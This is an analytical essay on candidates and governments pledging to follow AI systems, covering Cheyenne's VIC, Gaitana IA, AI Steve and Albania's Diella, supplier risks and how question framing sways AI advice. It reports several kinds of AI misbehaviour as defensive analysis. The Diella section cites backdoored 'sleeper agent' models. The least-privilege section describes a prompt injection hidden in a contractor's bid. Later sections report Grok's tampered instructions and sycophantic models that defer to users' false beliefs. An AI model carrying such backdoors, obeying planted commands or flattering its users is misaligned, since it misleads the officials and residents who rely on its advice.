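Miller promised to obey the AI, but he also endorsed the hybrid, so it was not just something a chatbot made up. In *Innovation and Integrity*, a guest column signed jointly with VIC in late June, Miller (2024) told residents that the AI would not replace human judgement and that final decisions would "always rest with elected officials". He was answering critics who had called the campaign a circus and questioned its legality, which may explain the change of tone. Two weeks later he again promised to obey the AI.

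Residents who read only the column could have believed they were voting for a mayor with an unusually well-informed adviser, while those who heard only the promise he repeated in July could have expected a mayor with no say. If Miller had won and then refused one of VIC's recommendations, both groups could have cited his campaign, one to defend the refusal and the other to condemn it.

### The demonstration and the vote

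Miller held a public demonstration at the county library on Friday 28 June. He had rebuilt VIC within hours of OpenAI closing his account. Rosenzweig-Ziff and Sampson describe rows of mostly empty chairs, a few friends and relatives, and a lectern with a sign reading "AI FOR MAYOR". After a short talk on the history of AI, Miller told the audience to direct their questions to a small computer and a tablet.

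One person asked whether city hall's computers could handle AI, and another asked whether VIC would take a pay cut. A third asked how VIC would make decisions that affect so many people. VIC called for balancing data with empathy and listed a six-part plan that included gathering data on public opinion and replying to residents at town halls. Almost any candidate could have given that answer, and although it showed that VIC could talk fluently about decisions, the audience did not see VIC make one.

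A better demonstration would have used a decision the council had already made. Miller could have given VIC the papers from an old meeting, published VIC's vote and reasons, and let residents compare them with what the council did and how it turned out. Voters would have learned more from ten such cases than from an evening of questions, provided someone else picked the cases and VIC had no access to later news about them.

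Residents had few other chances to examine VIC. Miller took it to an event in a park, where it answered no questions because of the wind, and he went to a mayoral debate without using it. One resident, Richard Garrett, emailed all the candidates to ask why the city had removed so many cottonwood trees from a park. VIC replied with a call for transparency and public input, and wrote that it was still developing its platform on such issues. Garrett thought the response was terrific, although it did not explain what VIC would have done about the trees.

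Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, compared a chatbot mayor to a cardboard cutout of a car, which looks like a car but cannot be driven. He was judging the chatbots of 2024, and his objection weakens as systems improve. The incumbent mayor, Patrick Collins, raised an objection that depends less on how capable the AI is. People felt unsafe at night in a downtown parking garage. Collins wanted them to feel safe, so the city was installing emergency call boxes even though the data did not support their fear. An AI could also recommend the call boxes, but only if someone had told it that people's feelings mattered as well as the crime figures.

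The primary took place on 20 August. Laramie County's *Election Summary Results Report* (2024) gives the unofficial count:

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick Collins | 6,286 | 57.0% |
| Rick Coppinger | 2,787 | 25.3% |
| Jenny Hixenbaugh | 974 | 8.8% |
| Victor Miller | 327 | 3.0% |
| Buddy Tennant | 292 | 2.6% |
| Justin Nadeau | 288 | 2.6% |
| Write-in | 82 | 0.7% |
| Total | 11,036 | 100% |

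Miller came fourth of six with 3% of the vote. The top two went on to a general election in November, though some reports treated the primary as the final result. Collins won the general election with 58.2%, according to Ballotpedia's *Mayoral election in Cheyenne, Wyoming (2024)*, which also gives a slightly later primary total of 11,041 votes, with the same 327 for Miller.

Gray told Thier that the AI message had not resonated with voters. Miller was heartened because he had only a handful of friends and relatives in the city, so most of his supporters must have been strangers. The vote count doesn't show whether the message resonated, because the ballot had no separate question about VIC and two of the other candidates did worse than Miller. Some of his 327 voters may have wanted an AI to govern, and others to annoy city hall.

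### The Millers try again

After his defeat, Miller founded the Rational Governance Alliance, which aims to let AI take full responsibility for decisions in public office while humans act as legal and physical intermediaries. In May 2026 he announced that he would run for the US Senate and his nephew Landon for Cheyenne City Council, both on that basis. McFarland (2026), in *Cheyenne Artificial Intelligence Candidate Sues For Spot On The Ballot*, reported in June that Landon had registered for the council race in Ward 1.

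Miller's application failed, again over a name. He filed as "Victor" alone, and Gray's office asked him to resubmit it in the proper form and to clarify that he was a qualified elector and not a bot. Miller sued, arguing among other things that requiring his surname violated his freedom of speech. He said in his complaint that people generally knew him as "Victor", though in his column two years earlier he had written that everyone in Cheyenne knew him as "Vic".

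On 29 May, a federal court refused to order Gray's office to put Miller on the ballot while the case continued. The Wyoming Secretary of State's *Secretary Gray Denies AI on the Ballot* (2026) summarises the court's findings that Miller was unlikely to succeed and had not suffered irreparable harm. Wyoming Public Media's *Secretary of state rejects AI from registering for U.S. Senate* (2026) says the court affirmed the rejection, which slightly overstates the ruling. A judge who denies a temporary order predicts the likely outcome without deciding the case, and Miller later amended his complaint.

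Gray presented the outcome as a victory over AI on the ballot. Yet Landon Miller, who made the same promise but put an ordinary name on his form, had no such trouble. Wyoming's officials have policed which names appear on the ballot and whether candidates are human, but they have let voters judge the promise to follow an AI.

### Colombia's Gaitana IA

Colombia's National Electoral Council made a similar distinction before the congressional election of March 2026. A project called Gaitana IA ("IA" is the Spanish abbreviation for AI) wanted to nominate an AI for Congress. The council refused to accept an AI as a candidate but accepted human candidates, who promised to vote in Congress as the project's online platform directed.

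The participants decide how the member of Congress votes, although the name suggests that an AI would. They discuss proposals and vote on them, while the AI organises the discussion and summarises material. The member must then vote as the majority of participants chose, whereas Miller's promise would have bound him to a machine's conclusion.

The AI could still have considerable influence over the result. Suppose a bill is 200 pages long and most participants read only a one-page summary. If the summary leaves out a clause that weakens protection for a river, they may approve a bill they would have rejected, even though nobody lied to them. A member who notices the omission has still promised to vote for the bill. The project could reduce this risk by letting a member send a question back to participants once, with a public explanation of what the summary missed.

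A platform's participants may also differ from the people who elected the member. For example, if 50,000 people vote for her and 2,000 take part in a decision, 1,001 participants can direct her vote, a number equal to about 2% of those who voted for her. Participants will probably have more free time and stronger opinions than the rest. Platforms should therefore publish how many people voted on each question as well as which side won.

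### Tama, Denmark and Brighton

Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, in April 2018. His posters showed a humanlike robot, and some foreign coverage described an AI candidate, but the legal candidate was Matsuda himself. He promised to use AI to analyse residents' petitions and weigh the likely effects of policies. He won 4,013 votes, about 9%, and came last of three. His share was larger than Miller's, though a three-candidate race is hard to compare with a six-candidate one.

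Denmark's Synthetic Party, which an artists' collective and a technology foundation set up in 2022, went further in letting an AI choose aims. Its figurehead was a chatbot called Leader Lars, and the party based its programme on texts that fringe parties had published since 1970. The founders hoped to represent the roughly one in five Danes who do not vote. The party needed about 20,000 signatures to enter the parliamentary election that November and fell far short, so it received no votes. Fringe-party texts are also a questionable guide to what non-voters want, because non-voters did not vote for those parties either.

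In Britain's July 2024 general election, businessman Steve Endacott ran in Brighton Pavilion with an avatar called AI Steve. Rosenzweig-Ziff and Sampson describe him as an AI investor who vowed to legislate with a bot as "co-pilot". Residents could talk to the avatar at any hour, and the software would turn their conversations into proposed policies. A panel of local volunteers would then score the proposals, and Endacott promised to vote in Parliament according to their scores. He received 179 votes, about 0.3% of those cast.

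| Campaign | Who asks the system | Who sets the aims | Who may override | What voters heard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tama, 2018 | Matsuda, as mayor | Matsuda | Matsuda | AI would analyse petitions and policies | 4,013 votes, third of three |
| Synthetic Party, 2022 | people who chat with Leader Lars | the chatbot, from fringe-party texts | any member who won a seat | a party for people who do not vote | not on the ballot |
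| AI Steve, 2024 | residents | residents, through a volunteer panel | Endacott in law, against his promise | he would vote as residents directed | 179 votes |
| Cheyenne, 2024 | Miller, with residents' emails | Miller, in VIC's instructions | Miller in law, against his promise | both a partnership and complete obedience | 327 votes, fourth of six |
| Gaitana IA, 2026 | participants | participants | members of Congress in law, against their promise | members would vote as the platform directed | council accepted human candidates only |

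In Tama and Cheyenne, the candidate who promised to limit politicians' discretion would also have run the AI system. A voter who distrusts politicians should worry about that, because a mayor who writes the system's instructions can shape its recommendations and then claim to have followed them.

### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long argued over whether a representative should be a *delegate*, who does what her constituents want, or a *trustee*, who does what she thinks is best for them. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would betray them.

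Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) argues that neither side can be wholly right, because a representative who only carries out orders is not really acting for anyone, and one who ignores what people want is hardly representing them. In Pitkin's view, a representative should use her judgement in her constituents' interest, but should not persistently go against their wishes unless she has a good reason and can explain it to them.

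Endacott and the Gaitana candidates offered to be delegates, since their instructions would come from people. Miller also promised obedience, but his instructions on each vote would have come from VIC, based on its own assessment of the documents, and not from Cheyenne's residents. In effect, Miller would have been VIC's delegate, and VIC would have been the trustee, with the discretion that Burke wanted for himself.

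When a candidate makes an ordinary pledge, such as not to raise property tax, voters can roughly predict how she will vote on a tax bill and decide whether they like it. A candidate who promises to follow an AI system commits to a procedure, and voters cannot predict its results unless they know the system well. The procedure can also change after the election. Miller replaced VIC mid-campaign with a version he described as mostly identical, and a mayor with a four-year term would probably replace the system several times, so it is unclear which version voters would have authorised.

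A candidate's promise to voters determines what they can blame her for in office. A mayor who promised to follow an AI's recommendations must break her word to stop a bad drainage plan that it recommends. If she had promised to use her own judgement, residents could fairly blame her for signing the plan.

Miller's supporters could reasonably reply that people may want a mayor who obeys precisely because they distrust her judgement, and that an exception for serious mistakes would give her an excuse whenever she dislikes an answer. This reply is strongest where the system has a good public record on similar decisions and the mayor has a bad one. Cheyenne's voters had no such record for VIC, so to accept a promise of obedience they had to trust Miller's opinion of the system.

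As a middle course, a candidate for mayor could promise to follow each recommendation unless she publishes specific reasons for refusing it. This comes close to Pitkin's standard and, in places with a rule against fettering discretion, is legally safer than a promise of obedience. The mayor would still decide what counts as a good reason, but voters could read her reasons and see whether she always finds one when the system opposes a certain kind of project, such as a sports centre.

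Winning an election would not show that most voters had approved any of these promises. If a mayor wins with 55% of the vote, and 40% of her supporters chose her mainly because of the AI, only 22% of voters chose her for that reason. Her other supporters may have liked her views on policing. A town that wants clearer consent could hold a separate vote on the arrangement, with a question that sets out the system's tasks and the mayor's powers.

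### Enforcing the promise

A voter who feels cheated usually has no legal remedy. American courts generally treat campaign promises as political statements, not contracts, so a judge would be unlikely to order Miller to cast VIC's vote. Some constitutions go further and protect a representative who changes her mind. Denmark's binds members of parliament only to their own consciences, not to directions from their electors, so a Synthetic Party member of parliament could have ignored Leader Lars.

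British law also weighs against binding pledges. In *Amalgamated Society of Railway Servants v Osborne* (1909), the House of Lords ruled against a trade union that funded members of Parliament who accepted the Labour Party's conditions. The ruling rested mainly on the limits of the union's legal powers, but one judge, Lord Shaw, objected to the pledge itself, arguing that members of Parliament must be free to use their own judgement. By his reasoning, a court would not have enforced a contract that obliged Endacott to vote as his panel directed.

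Lawmakers can make some promises enforceable. In the 2016 American presidential election, three electors in Washington State who had pledged to support Hillary Clinton voted for Colin Powell, and the state fined them $1,000 each. The Supreme Court upheld the fines in *Chiafalo v Washington* (2020). But presidential electors have a single task, which by long custom is to pass on the result of a vote already held, while a mayor makes thousands of decisions, many of which nobody foresaw at the election.

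Colombia's constitution binds mayors and governors to the programme they filed as candidates, and voters can petition for a recall vote after the first year. A Colombian mayor who filed a promise to follow an AI might face a recall for breaking it. The rule does not cover members of Congress, so the Gaitana candidates' promise depends on their word and their hopes of re-election.

Even with a legal remedy, someone would have to detect the breach. Miller offered to point a camera at his laptop to prove that he was copying VIC's answers. The footage would show if he changed an answer, but not if he had tried different wordings beforehand on another machine to find one that produced the result he wanted. Chatbots can also give different answers to the same question, so he could repeat it until he got the answer he wanted. If VIC favoured his preferred option 30% of the time and each answer were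 independent, five attempts would give him an 83% chance of getting it at least once.

A promise to use judgement is even harder to enforce, because a mayor who approves every AI recommendation can claim she agreed with them all. Candidates can make the promise easier to check by committing to specific acts, such as asking each question once, in public, and publishing written reasons within a week of every decision. A reporter can then check whether the reasons were published without working out what the mayor was thinking.

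## Choosing and controlling the system: Albania's Diella and the power of suppliers

Even if a mayor asks each question once, in public, the answer can still be skewed by the people who train the model, write its instructions, supply its data and decide when to update it. Voters did not elect these people, and the mayor's veto is little use against a distortion she cannot see.

### Who can change a recommendation first

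| Who | What they can change | Control | Its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | what the model tends to favour | a second system from another supplier | both may make the same mistakes |
| The agency that writes the instructions | the aims, and which options count | publish the instructions | a harmful line can look harmless |
| Whoever supplies the data | the facts behind the answer | test the system on past decisions | old cases do not reveal false new data |
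| Whoever approves updates | any of the above, overnight | fix the version until new tests are done | suppliers retire old versions |

Changing the instructions is probably the easiest way to interfere with the system. Suppose someone adds a line telling the town's system to prefer projects that the town can finish within two years. This sounds sensible, but it counts against storm drains that take three years to build, and it favors projects that the mayor can finish before the election in two years. If the town publishes the instructions, an east-side resident has a chance of noticing the change.

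In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and started publishing the instructions. Two months later, Grok produced public posts praising Hitler, and xAI again traced part of the problem to the instructions. Publishing them helped outsiders look for the cause but did not prevent the posts. A town would also need someone to check that the published instructions are the ones in use.

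Updates can cause unintended harm. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. A mayor already leaning towards a sports centre would have got poor advice from that version. The town could insist on keeping the same version until it has repeated its tests on a new one, but it will eventually have to switch because suppliers stop running old models.

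An auditor could test the system on 20 old council decisions, but if its advice looks good in 15 of them, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The model's training data may also have included the outcomes of those decisions. Someone also has to check any flood map a consultant supplies, because good results on old cases will not reveal that the map leaves out a new housing estate.

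A second system is most useful when it disagrees with the first, because the mayor then knows where to look. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the two systems may make the same mistakes. If each is wrong on 10 questions in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about one. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A second system also lets the mayor pick whichever answer she prefers, so the town should publish both.

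Someone other than the supplier or the mayor, such as the town's auditor, needs to be responsible for these checks. Albania gave most of the work to a single agency.

### What Diella was supposed to do

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella ("sun" in Albanian) would join his cabinet as a minister. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, he said it would manage and award all public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for government contracts. Firstpost quotes his aim of "a country where public tenders are 100 per cent free of corruption". The government gave no details of how humans would supervise the system.

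The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI in Albanian), which built Diella and runs the state's online services, gave a more modest account. McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports, citing AKSHI's director of AI, Enio Kaso, that procurement will not be left to Diella alone. Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, which summarises a New York Times article of January 2026, reports that the system would soon gather bids and assess which bidder was best qualified, and that people could audit its work.

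Although awarding a contract is a narrower task than setting a budget, the difference between these accounts matters for both. An official can veto a system's ranking of bidders, but has no recommendation to refuse if the system awards the contract itself.

### Diella's legal status

The president's decrees appointing the government made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning" of the virtual ministry, as quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*. They did not list Diella as an ordinary minister. This left open who would answer for a particular contract award. A year later, El País Uruguay's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, a report from the news agency EFE, noted that the government had never named a specific person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions.

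Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees. The court dismissed the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) explains that the court saw the provisions as directed at the prime minister alone, not as general rules it could review in the abstract. The court also held that the members had no standing to bring a dispute over the powers of state bodies. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

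The government won the case, but the court did not approve the appointment. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* reports that the request failed because of the limits on the court's jurisdiction. In its published reasons, the court described Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. It considered Diella a data-processing tool, not a minister or a ministry.

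The court added that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. Responsibility stays with the body or official to whom the law gives that power. If later courts follow this reasoning, Diella could not award a tender in its own right, despite Rama's promise in 2025, and an official would have to make the award and answer for it.

The court also set conditions for public bodies that use AI. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) lists a clear legal basis, human oversight, data protection, safeguards against discrimination, and the ability to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data. The last condition is harder to put into practice than to write into a rule. If the agency that runs the system also decides when to suspend it, that decision may fall to the people suspected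 of manipulating the data.

### What it had done by late 2026

Diella started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal, where it helps people find services and obtain documents. JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* repeats the government's own figures of 972,000 interactions by September 2025 and 36,000 documents bearing its digital seal. This use may have reduced petty bribery, since people no longer need to pay a clerk to hurry a document along, but the figures don't cover tenders.

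By September 2026, a year after the announcement, the project had produced few measurable results in procurement. Reida Kashta, who heads the Public Procurement Agency, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that month that it was "still in development", according to El País Uruguay. Officials had only just finished drafting the technical specifications.

The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, seems to have given conflicting dates for the start of AI use in procurement. In the Media and Information Agency's undated statement *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, she aimed to introduce it by "autumn of next year". On 7 October 2026, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) reported her saying that use would begin within the autumn. If she made the undated statement in late 2025, both dates mean autumn 2026. If she made it in 2026, she originally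 meant autumn 2027 and then brought the start forward by a year.

The earlier date seems more likely. The statement has "next autumn" in its headline and "autumn of next year" in its text, which match most naturally if she was speaking near the end of 2025. But a project with newly written specifications could hardly take over all tenders within weeks. Perhaps she meant a first stage, or the date was optimistic.

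In November 2026, Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement and announced that a second AI system, Gjoni, would "soon" join Diella. He also said that, contrary to what the government had first said, the process would not be closed off on Diella's screen, and anyone with concerns could check it by hand. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as expecting losing bidders to want to check every page. Diella had apparently not yet ranked or awarded any tenders.

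The change is an improvement, if the government carries it out. Losing bidders make good checkers because they know the market and have money at stake. A town that asks an AI about its budget has no such group. The west-side residents who wanted a sports centre also lost out, but few of them can assess a drainage estimate, and none would win a contract by finding a mistake in it.

### The inquiry into the agency

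Albania's special prosecutors for corruption and organised crime, SPAK, are investigating the alleged rigging of AKSHI's tenders. They allege that two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, set up a criminal group to rig them through methods that included violence and hostage-taking, according to Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI*. Newsit's *Σκάνδαλο στην Αλβανία* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 19 procurements with a combined budget of about €59 million. Agasi denies the accusations through his lawyer.

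A court placed AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy under house arrest in December 2025. Neither faced formal charges in January 2026, but by September El País Uruguay described Karçanaj as *imputada*, a Spanish term for someone who is formally accused but not necessarily on trial. The authorities had also frozen more than €40 million in property, vehicles and money. Police arrested Agasi on 26 August. In September a court put the head of the intelligence service under house arrest on suspicion of helping a suspect and disclosing secrets.

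None of these measures is a finding of guilt. No court had convicted anyone by early September, according to 24 Orë's *OCCRP* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears before SPAK* says Karçanaj was still reporting to prosecutors under a court order in November, and the investigation remained open. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) separates the prosecutors' case from wider, unproven political claims about Agasi.

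El País Uruguay reports no sign that anyone used the Diella platform to commit irregularities, and its development is not among the suspect tenders. A story that the AI minister itself had been caught stealing came from a satirical Croatian website. Holod's *Создателей борющегося со взятками ИИ-министра заподозрили в коррупции* (2026) notes that the speaker of Russia's lower house repeated the story at a meeting Vladimir Putin attended.

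The inquiry still matters for Diella because AKSHI built the system and runs it, along with much of the state's digital infrastructure. Andi Hoxhaj, a specialist on law and the Western Balkans at King's College London, asked whether Diella's creators could have set it up to let dubious contracts through or to give the government false data. There is no evidence that they did, but the question is fair for any system whose builder also controls its instructions and data.

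It would also be hard to rule out by testing. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A procurement system could pass every test on old tenders and still favour one company when its name appeared. Rigging a system this way would take skill and intent, and a corrupt official would probably find an easier way to favour a company.

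Emirton Suli, a procurement official, told prosecutors that another man fixed the criteria for tenders in advance and sent the finished documents to the working group from an email address that hid who had written them (Vox News, *Emirton Suli's testimony in SPAK*, 2026). His testimony remains an allegation. Rama argues for Diella on the grounds that software has no cousins to favour, but its criteria are still written by people who do. If Suli is right, an honest AI that scored the bids would have chosen the favoured company anyway, because someone had written the criteria to fit it.

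A safer design would split the work. The procurement agency could write the instructions, a technical agency could run the software, and the national audit office could hold the test cases and approve updates. Someone who wanted to steer a contract would then need help from several institutions. Splitting the work costs more and slows updates. It also fails if the same group has influence in all the institutions, a serious worry where an inquiry has reached the head of the intelligence service.

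### When the supplier withdraws

AKSHI built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, so part of the system lies outside Albania's control. The EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) lists dependence on technology that may come from non-European companies as one of the project's risks. A supplier has power over a government even if it never tampers with the system's advice, because it can stop providing the service.

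In June 2024, OpenAI closed Victor Miller's account because VIC, his chatbot in the Cheyenne campaign, broke the company's policy against political campaigning. OpenAI had explained that January that it did not allow people to build applications for campaigning or lobbying because it was still working out how persuasive its tools might be. Miller had a replacement running within hours, which shows that the ban was easy to evade and that VIC was fairly simple. A city would find it much harder to switch suppliers if it had connected its system to years of records and staff routines.

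VIC was part of a campaign, so the case does not show that OpenAI would cut off a sitting mayor. OpenAI's usage policies of 29 October 2025 still prohibit political campaigning and lobbying. They also prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including essential government services, without human review. A mayor who studies each recommendation before signing it would probably comply, but one who adopts recommendations by default might not. Suppliers revise such policies, so a town should check the version in force when it signs a contract and ask what happens if they change.

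The ban on campaigning might allow a candidate to govern with a system but not to demonstrate it to voters before the election, depending on how the supplier interprets "campaigning". Voters would then have to consent to an adviser they could not examine. An independent group could run the demonstration instead, though it should get the supplier's written agreement.

A town can reduce its dependence on its supplier in several ways. Its contract can require, say, six months' notice before the service ends, and give the town its own copy of the instructions, data and past answers. The town can keep a second supplier's system tested and ready. Or it can use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, so that no company can switch it off remotely. Such models are often weaker than the best commercial ones, and running them takes skilled staff, whom a town of 40,000 might have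 to share with its neighbours.

A town that changes suppliers also changes the system that advises its mayor. It could test the old and new systems on the same 20 past decisions and publish every case in which their recommendations differ. If the old system recommended drains in 14 cases and the new one in only six, residents should be told before the mayor relies on the new system.

The mayor also needs a plan for the weeks when no system is available. If she has only promised to take advice, she can ask an engineer, but if she has promised to follow the system in everything, she cannot keep her word and decisions may have to wait. Keeping a few staff who can do the work without AI is expensive, but they can also tell her when the recommendations are wrong.

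### Advice without the keys

A system that only recommends should not be able to carry out its recommendations. It needs to read budgets and flood records, but it does not need a password that lets it pay contractors, publish regulations or sign contracts. In computer security, giving each program only the access its task requires is called the *principle of least privilege*.

This is partly because people can trick an AI through the documents it reads. A language model receives both its instructions and its documents as text, and it may follow a command that someone has planted in a document, which is called *prompt injection*. A drainage contractor could hide a sentence in tiny white letters in its bid, telling the system to rank that bid first. If the system can only recommend, the mayor gets a bad ranking and may or may not notice. If it can also sign contracts, the town may owe the contractor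 $1.4 million before anyone has checked the ranking.

Ordinary mistakes are another reason to withhold the password from the system. If software can start the work, the mayor can only cancel it afterwards, with the costs that brings, instead of refusing it beforehand. An instruction to wait for her approval is weaker protection than withholding the password, because the system may misread the instruction or a planted command may override it.

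Diella's work on e-Albania shows where more access can be reasonable. Diella helps issue documents with an electronic seal, so its output can have legal effect immediately. A request for a birth certificate has one right answer, which the state already holds in a register, and a mistake is usually easy to correct. Neither is true of choosing a contractor, so if Albania brings Diella into procurement, it should not extend the power to seal documents to awarding contracts.

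An approved plan can be transferred to another computer automatically, without giving the AI any access, so a clerk doesn't have to spend time copying it. An ordinary program can release a payment only when the mayor has signed it and the contract matches the version she signed. For emergencies, the council can approve a fixed rule in advance, such as switching on the flood pumps when the water reaches a certain level, and a simple sensor can apply it at any hour.

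The town should also limit what the system can read and send. A system with access to sealed bids could reveal one company's price to another, and one that can send emails could tell a contractor that it has won. Even a system with access only to its own documents can greatly influence a mayor who signs whatever it recommends, but no money leaves the town's account until she signs.

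## Writing the question: how the official shapes the answer

Even a system that nobody has tampered with can only answer the question the mayor gives it. Writing that question gives her *agenda power*, influence over a result gained by choosing the question or the options. She has this power before the system recommends anything, and she keeps it even if she has promised never to use her veto.

### Three projects and three answers

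Suppose the mayor has narrowed the choice to three projects, each costing the full $2 million. Safer crossings would prevent three serious injuries a year, a new bus route would carry 400,000 trips a year, and storm drains would prevent $600,000 of flood damage a year. These figures are invented, but assume everyone in town accepts them.

If the official asks which project prevents the most injuries, the system will recommend the crossings. It will recommend the bus route if she asks which provides the most trips, and the drains if she asks which prevents the most property damage. All three answers are correct, so an auditor who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong with any of them.

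The aim is the easiest of these choices to spot, but the list of options can matter as much. A smaller drainage scheme for the two worst streets might leave enough money for some of the crossings, but the system won't suggest it if the mayor tells it to pick one of three options. A prudent-sounding constraint can also exclude a project without naming it, as "no new running costs" does with the bus route.

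The question also determines whose losses count. Suppose the town can protect only one of two streets. Drains on the first would prevent $400,000 of damage a year to ten large houses, and drains on the second would prevent $200,000 a year to forty small flats. A system asked to minimise property damage will choose the ten houses, while one asked to minimise the number of flooded homes will choose the forty flats.

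### Asking for the "best" project

The mayor might try to avoid these choices by asking only for the best project. The system then needs a value for each injury, bus trip and unit of flood damage to compare them. If she does not supply the values, the system will, whether or not it states them. Each row below shows the yearly benefit of each project under a different pair of values.

| Value of preventing one injury | Value of one bus trip | Crossings | Bus route | Drains | Best project |
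|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $1 | $450,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 | drains |
| $250,000 | $1 | $750,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 | crossings |
| $250,000 | $2 | $750,000 | $800,000 | $600,000 | bus route |

The mayor could use one of the official values that some governments publish for preventing an injury. But these values vary widely between countries, and any value above about $267,000 would rank the crossings first in every row.

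The recommendation also depends on the period the mayor asks about. Suppose the $2 million would run the bus route for four years, while the crossings and drains would last for twenty. With the values in the last row, the bus route is worth $3.2 million over four years and the crossings $3 million. Over five years, the crossings are worth $3.75 million, but the bus route is still worth $3.2 million because it has stopped running.

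Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) warn in *The social consequences of AI delegation* that people who treat a model's output as neutral information may import values they did not choose. They add that even under human supervision the machine may supply the framing, the alternatives and the default. The mayor can limit this by stating her values in the question, where residents can see them and object.

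### Wording and order

Language models can change their advice when a question is reworded, even if the facts stay the same. The mayor could describe the same drains as having a 90% chance of keeping the east side dry in a storm or a 10% chance of letting it flood. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports that, across seven models, switching the wording between possible gains and possible losses while keeping the odds fixed changed the category of recommendation in 36.8% of cases. This was far more often than when a model answered the same wording repeatedly. Three of the models also answered more conversational versions, and the rate was 14.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 32.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 56.5% for GPT-4o-mini.

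Politically loaded words can also move the answer. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with paired questions on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. One question in a pair might refer to "undocumented migrants" and the other to "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms moved answers by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, towards the side associated with the wording. The seven open-weight models switched sides in 16.9% of pairs and the three closed models in 4.2%. But the closed models differed greatly. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs and Claude Haiku 5.5 in less than 1%.

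Building a claim into the question had a larger effect, averaging 1.14 points. One version might stress the pressure immigration puts on public services, and the other its contribution to economic growth. Some of that effect may reflect agreement with the claim itself rather than a changed position on the policy. In the town, a question about "relief for flooded families" might get a more supportive answer than one about "subsidies for people who bought homes on a flood plain". Nobody seems to have tested such local questions, and the effect may be smaller where the parties have no fixed positions.

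Neutral rewording seems to change answers less. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' answers to 92 survey items with and without an instruction to pretend to be an American voter. Agreement between the two sets of answers was about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This does not contradict Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' results, because the instruction changed while the survey questions stayed the same.

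The order of the options has a smaller effect but is easy to exploit. In tests described in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model called JEV chose between pairs of statements. Reversing the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another, while repeating the same request changed it in only 1.4%. In the first study the model favoured whichever statement came second, but in the other it had almost no overall preference for either position, so a town could not correct for order with a fixed adjustment.

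Long lists make the problem worse. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models increasingly picked options near the top as the list grew, although the correct answers were spread evenly through it. Shuffling the options helps. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas with ten possible answers each, and placed every answer in each position about equally often. The models still slightly favoured the first position, but the overall effect of order was negligible. The town's three projects can be listed in only six orders, so it can try them all.

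### The asker's opinion

The mayor can also influence the answer by telling the system what she thinks. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 13 models short news items about 450 American policy dilemmas, with or without a user's opinion. With an opinion added, the share of answers that treated one position as the only defensible one rose from 18% to 38%, and the share that left out one side's facts or arguments rose from 9% to 28%. The omissions are probably worse for the mayor, because she can discount an overconfident tone but may not notice a missing fact.

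The models differed widely in how they responded to the user's opinion. On a 20-point scale from left to right, Llama-3.3-70B's answers to left-leaning and right-leaning opinions were 10.3 points apart, while Qwen3-32B's were 1.1 points apart. Kimi-K2.5 moved away from the user's opinion. Other AI models scored the answers, and their scores matched human ratings only moderately well, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

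Models may also defer to users on matters of fact. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, and that users' claimed expertise made little difference. A mayor who wrongly believes that the east side rarely floods should therefore leave that belief out when asking the model a question.

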